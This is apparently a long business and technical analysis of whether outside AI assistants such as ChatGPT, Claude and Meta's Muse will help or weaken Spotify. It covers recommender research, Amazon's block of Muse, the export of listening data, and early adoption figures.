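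One advantage of assistants over devices, for Spotify, is that they can pass on why someone wants music. A speaker can send Spotify data on which song someone played and when they turned it off, but not that they were training for a race or had friends coming to dinner. A person may mention this to an assistant without being asked, and Spotify can then choose music for the occasion. An assistant's ability to interpret requests makes it a riskier partner than a speaker, but it also makes the requests it sends to Spotify more informative.

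### Analysts who agree

Independent sources mostly support Spotify's use of AI in general. *Spotify's next challenge will be turning engagement into ad growth*, an analysis of the third-quarter results for 2025 by the market research company EMARKETER, comes closest to endorsing the argument about assistants. It counts playlists made through ChatGPT among the ways Spotify was turning machine learning into "content and monetization infrastructure". It also reports that analysts remained positive about Spotify because AI personalisation and new video products should earn higher margins, so profit could keep growing even as user growth levelled off.

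That supports the view that AI makes Spotify's service more valuable and cheaper to run, which would help the company even if nobody used an outside assistant. EMARKETER treats the ChatGPT integration as one more product in a successful year, and it wrote before the Claude and Muse integrations, which let an assistant do more.

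## The case that agents will weaken Spotify, or matter little to it

People doubt Söderström's argument for two opposite reasons. Some expect assistants to become so useful that Spotify turns into one of their suppliers. Others expect few people to use an assistant for music, so Spotify would avoid that danger but also miss most of the benefit.

### How an assistant could come between Spotify and its listeners

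Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, called the underlying idea "aggregation theory" in 2015. When many suppliers offer much the same thing online, power moves to the company that customers visit first, because it can send them to any supplier. As EconoTimes describes it, Söderström's plan places an outside assistant between the listener and Spotify's library. The assistant's owner could then become the company that listeners visit first.

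If the runner gets used to asking Muse for music, as they already do for reminders and train tickets, they will open Spotify's app less often. Spotify will then have fewer chances to show them a new audiobook or sell them a more expensive plan. Muse also remembers preferences between sessions and makes unprompted suggestions, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026). Within a few months, it could learn that the runner wants an hour of fast music at seven on Tuesdays without seeing Spotify's listening records.

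By then the runner may not care which service supplies the songs. Jimmy Iovine, who co-founded Interscope Records and helped launch Apple Music, told The New York Times in 2019 that the streaming services were utilities and all the same. *The Death of Spotify* (Gouveia, February 2026) quotes a harsher remark Iovine made on a podcast, that the services are "minutes away from being obsolete". Gouveia, who writes about the music industry, thought he might be right. Iovine didn't mention agents in that remark, and Spotify has kept adding subscribers since. But if the services are all the same, an assistant could easily swap one for another.

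A company whose AI agent can move listeners between music services can ask those services for payment. Spotify has announced no such fee for ChatGPT, Claude or Muse, but even a modest one would hurt because most of Spotify's revenue goes to rights holders. A 15% commission on the €4.90 a month from an average subscriber would cost Spotify about €0.74, more than two-fifths of its gross profit on that subscriber, unless rights holders shared the cost. Spotify has faced a similar fee from Apple, which charged up to 30% on subscriptions sold inside iPhone apps. Spotify stopped selling Premium that way in 2016 and later complained to the European Commission, which fined Apple €1.8 billion in 2024 over its rules for music-streaming apps.

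Musicians already depend on Spotify much as Spotify might come to depend on assistants. *The Spotify Paradox* (Young, 2026) describes how the duo Sylvan Esso removed their music in 2025 because Daniel Ek had invested in the defence company Helsing, then put it back about a year later. Their politics had not changed, but Amelia Meath, one of the duo, told fans that staying away was unsustainable if they wanted to keep employing their team. If listeners came to expect all their music through Muse, Spotify might find it just as hard to refuse Meta's terms.

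Söderström replies that Spotify keeps its direct relationship with listeners because its own systems choose and play the audio. He is partly right, since the runner pays for a Spotify account and Muse cannot move them to Apple Music unless they open an account there. But if Spotify only bills listeners while an assistant talks to them every day, the assistant's owner will know them better than Spotify does. His reply also does not address what Spotify would do if that owner demanded a fee.

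### What makes Spotify hard to leave

An assistant's owner has less bargaining power with Spotify if listeners would find it hard to leave. Some of what listeners have on Spotify is much easier to replace than the rest.

| What the listener has on Spotify | What happens if they leave | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Playlists and saved songs | Transfer tools can copy most of them | Low to moderate |
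| Recommendations based on taste data | The new service has to learn their taste | High for long-standing users |
| Shared playlists, group listening and family plans | Friends or relatives have to move too | High for those who use them |
| Podcasts | Most shows are free elsewhere | Low |
| Audiobooks | They lose any listening hours included in Premium | Moderate for regular listeners |

Listeners can move their playlists to another service, which weakens what looks like their strongest tie to Spotify. A listener may have spent years on a playlist, but it is a list of titles, and other services have nearly all of them. Apple Music has a tool for importing playlists, and independent services such as Soundiiz also transfer them.

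Agents could make switching services even easier. An agent with its own browser, such as Muse, could in principle copy a library to another service and cancel the old subscription for the user. Much of the difficulty of switching is tedium, which is what people most want agents to take over.

A saved library may also mean less to listeners than a record collection once did. MIDiA Research's *The Music Industry's Personalization Paradox* (2026) argues that algorithms have made discovery easier but weakened the sense of ownership and identity that people get from music. If so, people who mostly play what the recommender offers would lose little of their own by leaving Spotify. They would mainly miss the recommender, so Spotify's hold on them would depend on its taste data.

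Söderström defends that data by arguing that taste changes so fast that a copy would soon be out of date. But if so, a new service might also learn a new user's current taste fairly quickly, though it would still lack older history, such as the runner's favourites from 2008.

Social features are harder for an agent to replace. An agent can copy a shared playlist to another service, but the runner's friends would still have to agree to use it there. A family plan covers up to six people, so one person who wants to leave has to persuade the others or pay separately.

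Spotify is also adding reasons to open its app. According to Young, it made all 58 of Taylor Swift's official music videos available to Premium subscribers in September 2026, in the countries where it is testing video. Spotify says people who watch a full video play the song 64% more over the next three weeks. Those viewers were probably already keen on the song, and the videos are on YouTube too. Still, video gives people something to look at, unlike a playlist that Muse starts by itself.

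### The fear that agents would undercut whole industries

In 2026 investors worried about how agents would affect many businesses besides music. Yildirim mentions a thought experiment on Substack that had shaken the stock market. The investment research firm Citrini Research had published this piece, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, in February. It is a fictional account, written as if from 2028, of an economy damaged by the rapid success of AI.

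Part of Citrini's scenario concerns companies that profit from customers' habits and impatience. A hungry person tends to order from the delivery app already on their phone, even if another is cheaper. An agent can check every app each time, without defaulting to one. In the scenario, this destroys much of the profit of delivery apps, travel sites and payment networks. Shares in companies it named, including DoorDash and American Express, fell on the first trading day after it was published.

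Spotify benefits from habit too. Some subscribers stay because they have never considered leaving, and an agent that reviewed their spending might point out a cheaper service. But the saving would be small, because the main music services charge flat monthly fees within a few dollars of one another. A delivery app's price can differ with every order, whereas someone who has paid for a month of music has no reason to compare services before each song.

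Spotify's shares had already fallen sharply before Citrini's essay came out, and investors had other worries about AI, such as AI-generated music. In October, Matthew Dolgin, an analyst published in Morningstar's *SPOT*, attributed the rise in Spotify's shares after its results more to "quelling fears" than to the results. He doesn't name the fears in the headline of his note, so it is weak evidence that Söderström had reassured investors about agents in particular.

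### Amazon's block of Muse

Spotify announced its partnership with Muse on 23 September 2026, three days after Amazon blocked Muse from its shop. Muse was downloaded more than 730,000 times in its first five days, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026). Some of its users were using it to shop on Amazon.

Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of Sunday 20 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions they had agreed to.

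Amazon gave several reasons:

- Muse does not identify itself as an agent while browsing, which Amazon's terms require.
- It appears to capture and store customers' login details.
- It can look at account pages and past purchases when a user asks it to.
- It bypasses the personalisation on Amazon's pages, so it may show people products that don't suit them.

Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, also compared Muse to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

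Meta had addressed one of these points when it launched Muse, saying that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Meta stores those details securely, and the agent can use them without seeing them. Meta did not answer reporters' questions about the block itself. A month later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was conciliatory, saying that not everyone wants to be an early adopter and that Meta would work with companies on terms that suited them (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*).

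Amazon's stated reasons for blocking Muse leave out its advertising business. Companies pay Amazon to show their products to shoppers, and a shopper who sends Muse does not see those ads. Radar Digital's *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $78 billion over 12 months. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that outside agents had not caused that quarter's disappointing advertising growth. That is plausible, since Muse was new and Amazon had blocked it within two weeks of its launch, but advertising could still be a reason to keep Muse out.

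Amazon wants customers to use its own assistant rather than outside agents. Jassy says he expects to work with general-purpose agents but thinks Alexa for Shopping will be the main one people use on Amazon (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well as Meta's. Amazon was already suing Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its users. An appeals court ruled against Amazon in that dispute in August but left it free to block agents that break its terms.

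By late November, Meta and Amazon were negotiating. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reported that advertising and search were the main issues. Both concern what a shopper sees before buying, which Amazon controls on its own site.

### Why Spotify and Amazon chose differently

Much of the difference comes from advertising, which Spotify depends on much less than Amazon does. If assistants kept free listeners away from every ad, Spotify would lose only about a twentieth of its gross profit. It would lose more later if those listeners had fewer reasons to subscribe.

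Mistakes also do less harm in music. A listener can skip a song that an agent chose badly, while an agent that orders the wrong washing machine causes a return and perhaps a dispute over who should pay.

The two companies also faced different decisions. Muse used Amazon's store through a browser, without an agreement, and had access to whatever the customer could see. Spotify agreed to a connector, which lets it decide which operations to offer and, by Söderström's account, withhold its listening records. Amazon might have accepted a similar connector, and Spotify might object if an agent read people's accounts through a browser.

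Amazon also had less to lose by refusing agents. Its delivery network and range of goods are hard to match, so many customers will return to its site even if their agent can't use it. If Spotify had turned Muse away, Meta could have offered Apple Music or YouTube Music, which have almost the same songs. Spotify's openness may therefore be partly a sign of weakness, although Söderström presents it as a strength.

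Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify, whose software runs many online stores, have also given Muse access, according to Herrera. Walmart opened its Black Friday offers to Muse in November (Tom's Guide, *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping*). According to AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), customers can use Muse to search and compare Walmart's products, but Muse cannot see their shopping history. Spotify describes its own arrangement in similar terms.

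Walmart's choice makes it harder to argue that shops should block agents and music services should welcome them. A company's market position also matters. Walmart can hope to win orders from Amazon, which sells more online and so has more to lose. Spotify resembles Amazon because it is the largest music subscription service, and it would mainly risk losing customers if an assistant compared services afresh. But Walmart's approach makes more sense for Spotify, because Spotify relies on subscriptions and has much the same catalogue as its rivals.

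The dispute also shows that an assistant's owner does not always set the terms. Meta is negotiating with Amazon because Muse is less useful without the largest online shop. But Muse kept growing during the block, and Meta's shares rose by more than 11% the day after the block began. Deutscher took the rise as a sign that investors did not expect the block to make Muse less popular. Spotify would have less bargaining power than Amazon, because Meta could replace Spotify more easily.

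### The view that agents will matter little to music

Jassy has made the clearest case against outside agents, though he was talking about shopping. He said few customers use them because the experience is "still not great, nor more convenient" than going directly to a shop, where they can order with one click. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument applies even better to music, because pressing play is easier than buying something and people do it far more often.

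A person who wants yesterday's playlist can open Spotify and tap it. Getting it from an assistant means describing it, waiting for the tool call, and perhaps tapping a link that opens Spotify anyway. An assistant saves effort mainly when the listener wants something unusual, such as an hour of music at a set tempo. Listeners who don't want to choose songs don't need an assistant either, because AI DJ and Spotify's automatic playlists already choose for them.

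Dolgin's outlook for Spotify fits the view that agents will matter little to it, although he does not argue this directly. He calls the outlook bright because the worldwide streaming market can grow and Spotify has many ways to earn more from each subscriber. His short summary of Spotify's strategy does not mention assistants made by other companies.

Public evidence on how people start listening is thin and old. When Spotify listed its shares in 2018, it told American regulators that its own playlists accounted for about 31% of listening, up from less than 20% two years earlier. The rest came from sources such as albums, searches and listeners' own playlists, which supports the idea that people often know what they want to hear. But the figures predate AI DJ and conversational assistants, and they don't separate habit from deliberate choice. The rise in the playlists' share also shows that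 people will let software choose more of their music if it makes listening easy.

The evidence on the use of agents is better, and most of it is about shopping. In October, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and that more than a quarter of its users had shopped with it. Even if all 10 million also used Spotify, they would make up little more than 1% of Spotify's monthly active users. Amazon says that over 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the past year. Although that total includes anyone who tried it once, the gap suggests that people take up an assistant more readily inside a service they already use, which would favour Talk to Spotify over ChatGPT or Muse.

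Agent use is growing very fast, however. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Forter, which detects fraud for online shops. In the week of Black Friday and Cyber Monday, agents' orders were running at 115 times the level of a year before, and Muse's downloads had passed 20 million. Such a rise is possible only from a tiny base, and Forter's figures cover only its own clients. But the figures make it risky to assume that agents will stay marginal because they were marginal in 2025.

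People who shop with agents may not also use them for music. Some retail experts in CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* regard shopping by agent as a "natural evolution from search". Shopping often begins with a search, and the average agent order in Forter's data was $229, enough to justify some research. Listeners have less reason to research a song they can play at no extra cost. In September, Newton (2026) asked in *Muse is having a moment* whether consumer agents were the future or a mirage. People could find agents useful for music but use them only occasionally.

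If that happens, assistants will have little effect on Spotify, good or bad. The earlier estimate of €1.3 billion from fewer cancellations assumed an effect on every subscriber. If only one in ten subscribers used Spotify through an assistant, and the effect on each was the same, the gain would be about €135 million, spread over several years.

Söderström's answer to this view is the "really good adoption" he reported in October, which could mean 1% of listening or 10%. Muse's scheduled playback would be a stronger reply, because it starts the music without even a tap on yesterday's playlist. The runner's listening would be as habitual as before, but it would begin in Meta's app, so strong habits alone do not protect Spotify from disintermediation.

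## Whether an outside assistant could choose music as well as Spotify

If Muse starts the runner's music every Tuesday morning, Spotify's main protection is that Muse still needs it to choose the songs. That protection depends on how much Spotify's taste data adds to what an assistant can work out from general knowledge and from the runner.

### How recommenders learn from listeners

The classic method of recommending music is collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of people with similar habits. Suppose a service has four listeners and five tracks. In this table, 1 means the person often plays the track.

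| | Track A | Track B | Track C | Track D | Track E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The service first measures how similar each person is to the runner. One common measure divides the number of tracks two people share by the square root of the product of their track totals. Ana shares two tracks with the runner, so her similarity is 2/√(2 × 3), or 0.82. Ben shares one, which gives 0.41, and Chloe shares none, which gives zero.

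The service then scores each track the runner hasn't played by adding up the similarities of the people who play it. Track C scores about 1.2 (Ana plus Ben), track D scores 0.41 (Ben plus Chloe) and track E scores zero, so the service recommends track C. Tracks C and D have two listeners each, so a popularity chart would rank them equally. The service needs no data on what either track sounds like.

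The runner can describe their own row of the table to an assistant, but not the rows for Ana, Ben and Chloe, which the recommendation came from.

A real table of listeners and tracks is mostly empty, because even a keen listener plays a tiny fraction of the catalogue. Two people with the same taste may have played none of the same tracks. Recommenders therefore learn a vector, a list of numbers, for each listener and each track. Training starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until a listener's vector and a track's vector together give a high score if the person plays the track and a low score if they don't.

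If each vector had only two numbers, the runner's might be (0.9, 0.2) and track C's (0.8, 0.1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives track C a score of 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74. If track E's vector is (0.1, 0.9), its score is only 0.27. Real vectors have many more numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning.

Playlists are another source of track vectors. *FusID* (2026) describes a method borrowed from language processing, which treats each track as a word and each playlist as a document. Tracks that appear in similar playlists get similar vectors. Spotify's listener vectors draw on several years of activity, according to AI Engineer's summary of a talk at its 2025 conference, and Spotify can reuse them for search and recommendation.

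### From a written request to a track

Vectors learned from plays can't be used to work out what "old classics for slow dancing" means. A language model can interpret the phrase, but then has to match it to particular recordings. *Text2Playlist* (2025), a paper from the streaming service Deezer, describes a model that turns a request into tags. If a user asks for 1990s music for work, the model adds a tag for music to focus to, and Deezer then looks for tracks with matching tags. Music experts assign some of the tracks' tags, and software assigns others by analysing recordings or listeners' playlists.

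A general chatbot working alone would more likely write out artists and titles, which other software must match to recordings. *Text2Tracks* (Palumbo, Penha and colleagues, 2025) tested an alternative at Spotify, in which the model writes a track's identifier directly. The model used semantic identifiers, which are short series of codes designed so that similar tracks begin with the same codes. *Semantic IDs for Music Recommendation* (2025) calculates that four codes with 64 possible values each can distinguish about 16 million tracks.

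Palumbo and colleagues trained a small language model on about a million pairs of playlist titles and tracks. They tested it on 513 titles of playlists made by Spotify's music editors and counted how many of the editors' tracks appeared among its first ten suggestions.

| What the model wrote for each track | Average matches in ten suggestions |
|---|---|
| A random number | 0.140 |
| Artist and title | 0.182 |
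| Codes based on the titles of playlists containing the track | 0.180 |
| Codes based on which tracks share playlists | 0.270 |

Codes based on shared playlists did 48% better than artists and track titles, while codes based on words brought no improvement. Other people's playlists therefore provided useful information that the words did not. The scores are low partly because the test had only about five correct tracks per playlist title and counted a suitable song as a miss if the editors had left it out.

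The experiment is good evidence that behavioural data is valuable, but only limited evidence that today's assistants would choose music less well than Spotify. The model was far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, and Palumbo and colleagues didn't personalise its suggestions.

### Spotify's foundation model and its "large taste model"

A foundation model is a large model that a company trains once and then uses for many purposes. *AI Product Management at Spotify*, a November 2026 post by Lindström, Vohra and Corona, describes Spotify's foundation model as a language model built for recommendations and designed to refer to real items on the service. Other Spotify teams build it into the features that listeners use.

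Vohra, who leads product work on that model, also co-wrote the fullest technical account of a Spotify model of this kind, *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (De Nadai, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026). The team started with a small, openly available language model and added codes for the items in a catalogue. They first taught the model what the codes meant, leaving the rest of it unchanged so that it kept its general knowledge. Then they trained the whole model to predict what a listener would play next, answer searches and explain its recommendations. The model can mix words and codes in one answer, and a filter allows only codes that match catalogue items.

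They compared the model with Spotify's existing systems on records of past behaviour from a catalogue of more than ten million items. The episode a listener went on to play appeared in the new model's top ten 58% more often than in the existing systems' top ten. The gain was 46% for audiobooks and 24% for podcast series. These are large improvements over systems that Spotify had refined for years. However, the comparison doesn't show how listeners would respond to the new recommendations, and it covered podcasts, audiobooks and artists, not songs. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues, 2026) describes the deployment of a similar approach for podcasts in the live service.

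One finding seems to contradict Text2Tracks. The model made about a quarter fewer correct suggestions when artists' codes were based on shared playlists than when they were based on the sound of the artists' music. But both versions learned from what people had played, so the result concerns how best to label artists and doesn't show that a recommender can do without listening data.

Spotify uses the phrase "large taste model" mainly with investors. It probably refers to the foundation model or something closely related, since Söderström has also called it a "taste LLM" (large language model). On the August call, transcribed by StatementDog, he explained that Spotify's older recommenders had stopped improving when the company gave them more data or made them larger. Language models that learn from sequences had kept improving, so Spotify bet that a model trained on sequences of listening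 would also keep improving.

Norström said on the same call that the model learns from 3.4 trillion events that users generate every day. That is about 4,400 events per monthly user, far more than the number of songs anyone could play in a day. "Events" must therefore include much smaller actions than plays, skips and saves, so the total is a poor measure of how much Spotify knows about anyone's taste.

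Söderström also reported results from Autoplay, which keeps music going when an album or playlist ends. In the two months after the taste model took over, people used Spotify on more days, listened to Autoplay for longer and abandoned it less often. In Spotify's chat features, listening time rose by a double-digit percentage. He gave no other figures for these improvements and didn't describe the comparison behind them. They are plausible given De Nadai and colleagues' results, but much harder to assess.

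He called the taste model one "that no competitor can buy". That is true of any model a company keeps to itself, but a competitor might still be able to build one as good. Spotify also hasn't finished the change. Lindström describes a related project to combine abilities now spread across several systems, and says the larger question of how to organise them is still open.

### Words against listening records

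Spotify's own researchers have run the experiment that comes closest to testing whether an outside assistant could choose music as well as Spotify. In *Textual User Taste*, Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a short description of each listener's taste, covering music, podcasts, audiobooks and daily rhythms. Spotify now produces these descriptions for millions of users. The researchers compared the descriptions with the vectors Spotify learns from listening, first in predicting which tracks people would play and then in ranking search results.

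| Information about the listener | Predicting future tracks (score out of 1) | Ranking search results (gain over no information) |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 0.937 | 0.9% |
| Vector learned from listening | 0.956 | 1.7% |
| Both | 0.962 | 2.2% |

The score for predicting future tracks is 1 if the right track always comes first, and ranking it second earns half a point. The vector beat the description in both tests, but only narrowly when predicting tracks. Using both worked best, although it improved track predictions over the vector alone for only about 30% of listeners.

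The experiment mainly shows that turning a listening history into words loses little of its value. A language model wrote the descriptions from Spotify's listening records, and the system that ranked the tracks had trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of what people played. ChatGPT would have neither the records nor that training, so the experiment doesn't show that it could nearly match Spotify with a good description of the runner.

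In another of their tests, which is closer to an assistant's situation, a language model ranked five tracks, one of which the listener later played. It scored 0.656 with no description of the listener, 0.776 with a description of the listener, and 0.477 with a description of someone else, barely above the 0.457 that random guessing would give. The model therefore did better than chance with general knowledge alone, and better still when it knew the listener's taste. But picking from five tracks is much easier than picking from a whole catalogue.

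In *Explainable Recommendations at Scale*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how Google gave its Gemini model the complete listening histories of YouTube Music users. Gemini divided each person's taste into groups, suggested artists they hadn't played and wrote a reason for each suggestion. In a live experiment, engagement with the app's discovery sections rose by 22.43%.

That is a big effect, and the model had no special training in music recommendation. But listeners got the new suggestions together with written explanations, so some of the gain may have come from the explanations. Gemini's suggestions also supplemented YouTube Music's collaborative filtering rather than replacing it. Like the Spotify results, this result supports combining a language model with listening data.

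Entrants in a 2026 research competition on conversational music recommendation reached a similar design. *Two Views, One Voice* (Yoo and Yoo, 2026), which came third in the industry track, combined keyword search, a specially trained language model and a conventional ranking system. Another entry, *Multi-Modal Semantic Expansion with Constrained LLM Reranking for Conversational Music Recommendation* (2026), gives one reason for such a design. When a language model ranks a long list, the order in which it reads the tracks affects the result. An assistant would therefore do better ranking a shortlist from a search system than sorting thousands of songs.

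Some tests of language models alone are out of date. *SongSage* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's first choice was right at most 18.94% of the time in a test of how well models understand playlists, but OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and its current models are much more capable.

### Invented songs and popular songs

A language model can recommend a song or artist that doesn't exist. Gemini invented a singer with a plausible American-sounding name, Gavin DeBardeleben, and made up Khmer names by combining real syllables. Liu and colleagues removed such artists by checking every name against Google's database of real people and things.

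Models also misread real titles. NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese streaming service, found that its agent could take a request for "Africa" to mean the continent instead of the song by Toto. *Melo* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent was made to check its interpretation against the service's catalogue and user activity before acting. On deliberately difficult requests, the share of songs and artists it misidentified fell from 17.4% to 9.6%.

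These errors give Spotify little protection. An assistant can check titles through a connector to any large music service.

A preference for popular music is harder to correct. Text2Tracks tended to choose well-known tracks, which suited a request for Christmas hits but would be less useful to someone looking for unfamiliar music. NetEase's agent fell back on general hits when a request was so specific that few tracks matched. For "niche Icelandic post-punk", its first search found three tracks, and the agent instead widened the search to Nordic countries and alternative rock. The wider search produced 42 tracks and a playlist of 15, which avoided irrelevant hits but dropped part of the request.

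Collaborative filtering favours popular music too, because it has more data on popular tracks. But it may work better than a language model for a band that few people have written about. The model has little text to learn from, whereas a few hundred listeners could be enough for Spotify to connect the band with similar ones. Spotify's advantage over an assistant is therefore probably greater for obscure music than for a playlist of famous running songs.

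### What a listener can take out of Spotify

Listeners can take a copy of their history elsewhere. European law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, and Spotify lets users download theirs from its website. The standard package includes the past year's listening, playlists, saved items and searches. Users can also request their extended streaming history, which goes back to the start of the account and can take up to 30 days to arrive. This longer history shows when each track played, for how long and why it stopped.

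The runner could give these files to ChatGPT or Claude and ask for a running playlist. Someone who has played 30 tracks a day for ten years will have about 110,000 entries, but the assistant can write a short program to find the artists the runner plays most and the songs they rarely skip, without reading every entry.

A useful summary may need very little of that history. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, asked 64 Deezer employees to rate descriptions of their musical taste. Three language models wrote the descriptions, using only 15 tracks for each. Participants rated descriptions of their own taste well above those of other people's. It made no significant difference whether the tracks came from the past 30 days or the past year.

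It is easier for people to recognise a description of their taste than to get good recommendations from it, and Sguerra and colleagues found only a weak link between the two. In their recommendation test, two of the three models did better with tracks from a longer period, partly because the test used music from the whole year. Descriptions also suited people with narrow tastes better than those with broad ones. One participant usually listened to a lot of reggae, but the descriptions didn't mention it. Fifteen tracks may therefore be enough to make a decent playlist but not to cover everything a person likes.

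An exported history also goes out of date, though perhaps not within the two or three weeks that Söderström mentioned. Fazelnia and colleagues' results suggest that a listener's long-term taste changes more slowly than that. When they rewrote their descriptions of listeners after a week, about 94% of the underlying information was the same. That information covers long periods, so it was bound to be fairly stable, but the old favourites in Söderström's running mix are stable too. An old export would be more of a problem for someone who wants new releases.

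Its greater weakness is that it contains only one row of the table. ChatGPT would have to replace the other rows with what it has learned from reviews, forums and published playlists. That often works for well-known music, because people write about which artists sound alike. Apple, Amazon and Google don't have this problem because they have millions of rows from their own services, and a former Spotify user's export could give any of them that user's row.

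### Limits on developers

Spotify has stricter rules for companies that want to collect its data automatically. With a user's permission, an app can request their recently played tracks, 50 at a time, and their top tracks over periods of up to about a year. That would be enough for a description like the ones in Deezer's study. But Spotify's developer terms forbid using its content to train an AI model or otherwise feeding it into one. Spotify's integrations with ChatGPT and Claude give its results to a language model, so they presumably depend on separate permission.

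Spotify has also reduced what new apps can get from it. In November 2024 it stopped giving them its recommendations, lists of related artists and measurements of each track's tempo and other qualities. An independent developer who wants songs at 170 beats per minute now has to find the tempo elsewhere. In 2025 Spotify began granting wider access only to established businesses with at least 250,000 monthly users.

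These rules apply to developers, not to a person who downloads their own history and uploads it to an assistant. Spotify made this distinction in a 2025 dispute over a group called Unwrapped, which had gathered listening data from thousands of users and sold information about their favourite artists to an AI company for $55,000. Spotify said that users could do as they wished with their own data, but that collecting and selling it in this way broke its developer terms.

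So the rules make it difficult for an AI company to assemble a large table from Spotify's data, but they let individual users export their own data. For now the main obstacle for individuals is effort, since few people will request a file, wait for it and upload it every few months. An agent with a browser could do some of that work.

### Whether context can replace history

An assistant can use a person's calendar and conversations to correct a weakness in listening data, which doesn't show why someone played a song. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) explains that the company had long treated everything people played as a sign of their taste, including music for sleeping and songs they put on for children. Someone who tells Claude they need lullabies for a baby has made clear that the request doesn't reflect their own taste.

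Clear requests change recommendations. When Fazelnia and colleagues added phrases such as "more jazz" to listeners' descriptions, the share of matching tracks in the top 20 rose from 56% to 74%. Adding situations such as falling asleep or deep focus had even larger effects. But adding "no electronic music" led to more electronic music, because the system responded to the genre and not to the "no". An assistant's language model would normally interpret the request correctly and could remove those tracks, so the assistant could handle such requests better than a simple recommender.

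Knowing the purpose doesn't always help, though. *Read Between the Tracks* (Hausberger, Jósár and Schedl, 2026) tested five small language models on ranking tracks by both a listener's taste and reason for listening. The models did better when the listener's musical preferences implied the reason than when the prompt stated it. The study was preliminary and its models were much weaker than those in current assistants, but it is a reason not to assume that more context always improves the choice.

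Context and listening history also provide different information. The assistant can see from the training plan that the runner needs an hour of music at a certain tempo, but not which of the many suitable songs they love or are tired of. It can ask for a few favourite artists, and its choices should improve as the runner reacts to them. Until then, it will know less about a long-standing subscriber's taste than Spotify does.

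None of these studies had the same people compare Spotify's playlists with ones that ChatGPT, Claude or Muse chose without Spotify's help. On the available evidence, Spotify would probably choose better for long-standing users, especially those with unusual tastes. For a simple request, such as upbeat songs for a run, an assistant that knows a few of the runner's favourites could choose well enough that many people wouldn't notice the difference.

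The result could be different for an assistant whose owner also runs a music service. Google has Gemini, YouTube Music's listening records and, for people who use Google Calendar, the time of the run. It could combine language, context and listening history, the approach the research supports, without needing anything from Spotify.

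## Whether assistants will bring listeners to Spotify or to a rival

Choosing songs well helps Spotify only if the assistant sends it the request. When a listener asks for running music without naming a service, the assistant chooses one, and some assistants belong to companies that sell their own music subscriptions.

### Use so far

Söderström's phrase "really good adoption" is still the only public description of how much people use Spotify through outside assistants. Spotify has not disclosed how many people have linked their accounts, how often they use the link, how much listening starts that way or how many of them later subscribe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have not published figures for their Spotify connectors either, and no third party has published measurements.

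Spotify says more about the AI features in its own app than about the connectors. According to AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Spotify Technology SA Earnings Call* (2026), Norström told investors that roughly a quarter of active users used AI features such as DJ. Around 14 million of the first 100 million people offered Prompted Playlist were already using it. Companies tend to publish numbers that flatter them, so Spotify's silence about the connectors suggests they are used much less, though its partners may also limit what it can reveal.

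Other companies with apps in ChatGPT reported little use in the first half of 2026. Bloomberg interviewed app makers in March and described a sluggish start in *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026). ChatGPT had more than 300 integrations by then, but users had trouble finding them, and the partner companies had limited what the integrations could do. Glenn Fogel, the chief executive of the travel company Booking, called the traffic from ChatGPT "quite small" and said it was easier to find listings on Booking's own site, according to GMT8 Press. OpenAI replied that it was still early in building the platform, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps*.

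By May there were almost 900 apps in ChatGPT and 353 connectors in Claude, according to Modern Retail (2026). But Dimitri Ewald of Alpic, a French company that builds such apps, described adoption as "pretty low". His assessment is more convincing because he has a commercial interest in making the apps sound popular.

Those reports are mostly about shopping and travel, where people have to trust an assistant with a purchase. Playing a song carries no such risk, so Spotify could be doing better than Booking. OpenAI has also changed ChatGPT since then, adding automatic app recommendations during conversations in September, along with "Dots", agents that keep working over time much as Muse does (Shipper, 2026, *Vibe Check*).

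Even a small share of ChatGPT's audience would be a lot of people. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If 1% of them used Spotify in ChatGPT, that would be 12 million people, or about 1.5% of Spotify's monthly active users. At 10%, it would be 120 million, or about 15%. An executive could call either figure good adoption.

### Why total user growth doesn't show the effect

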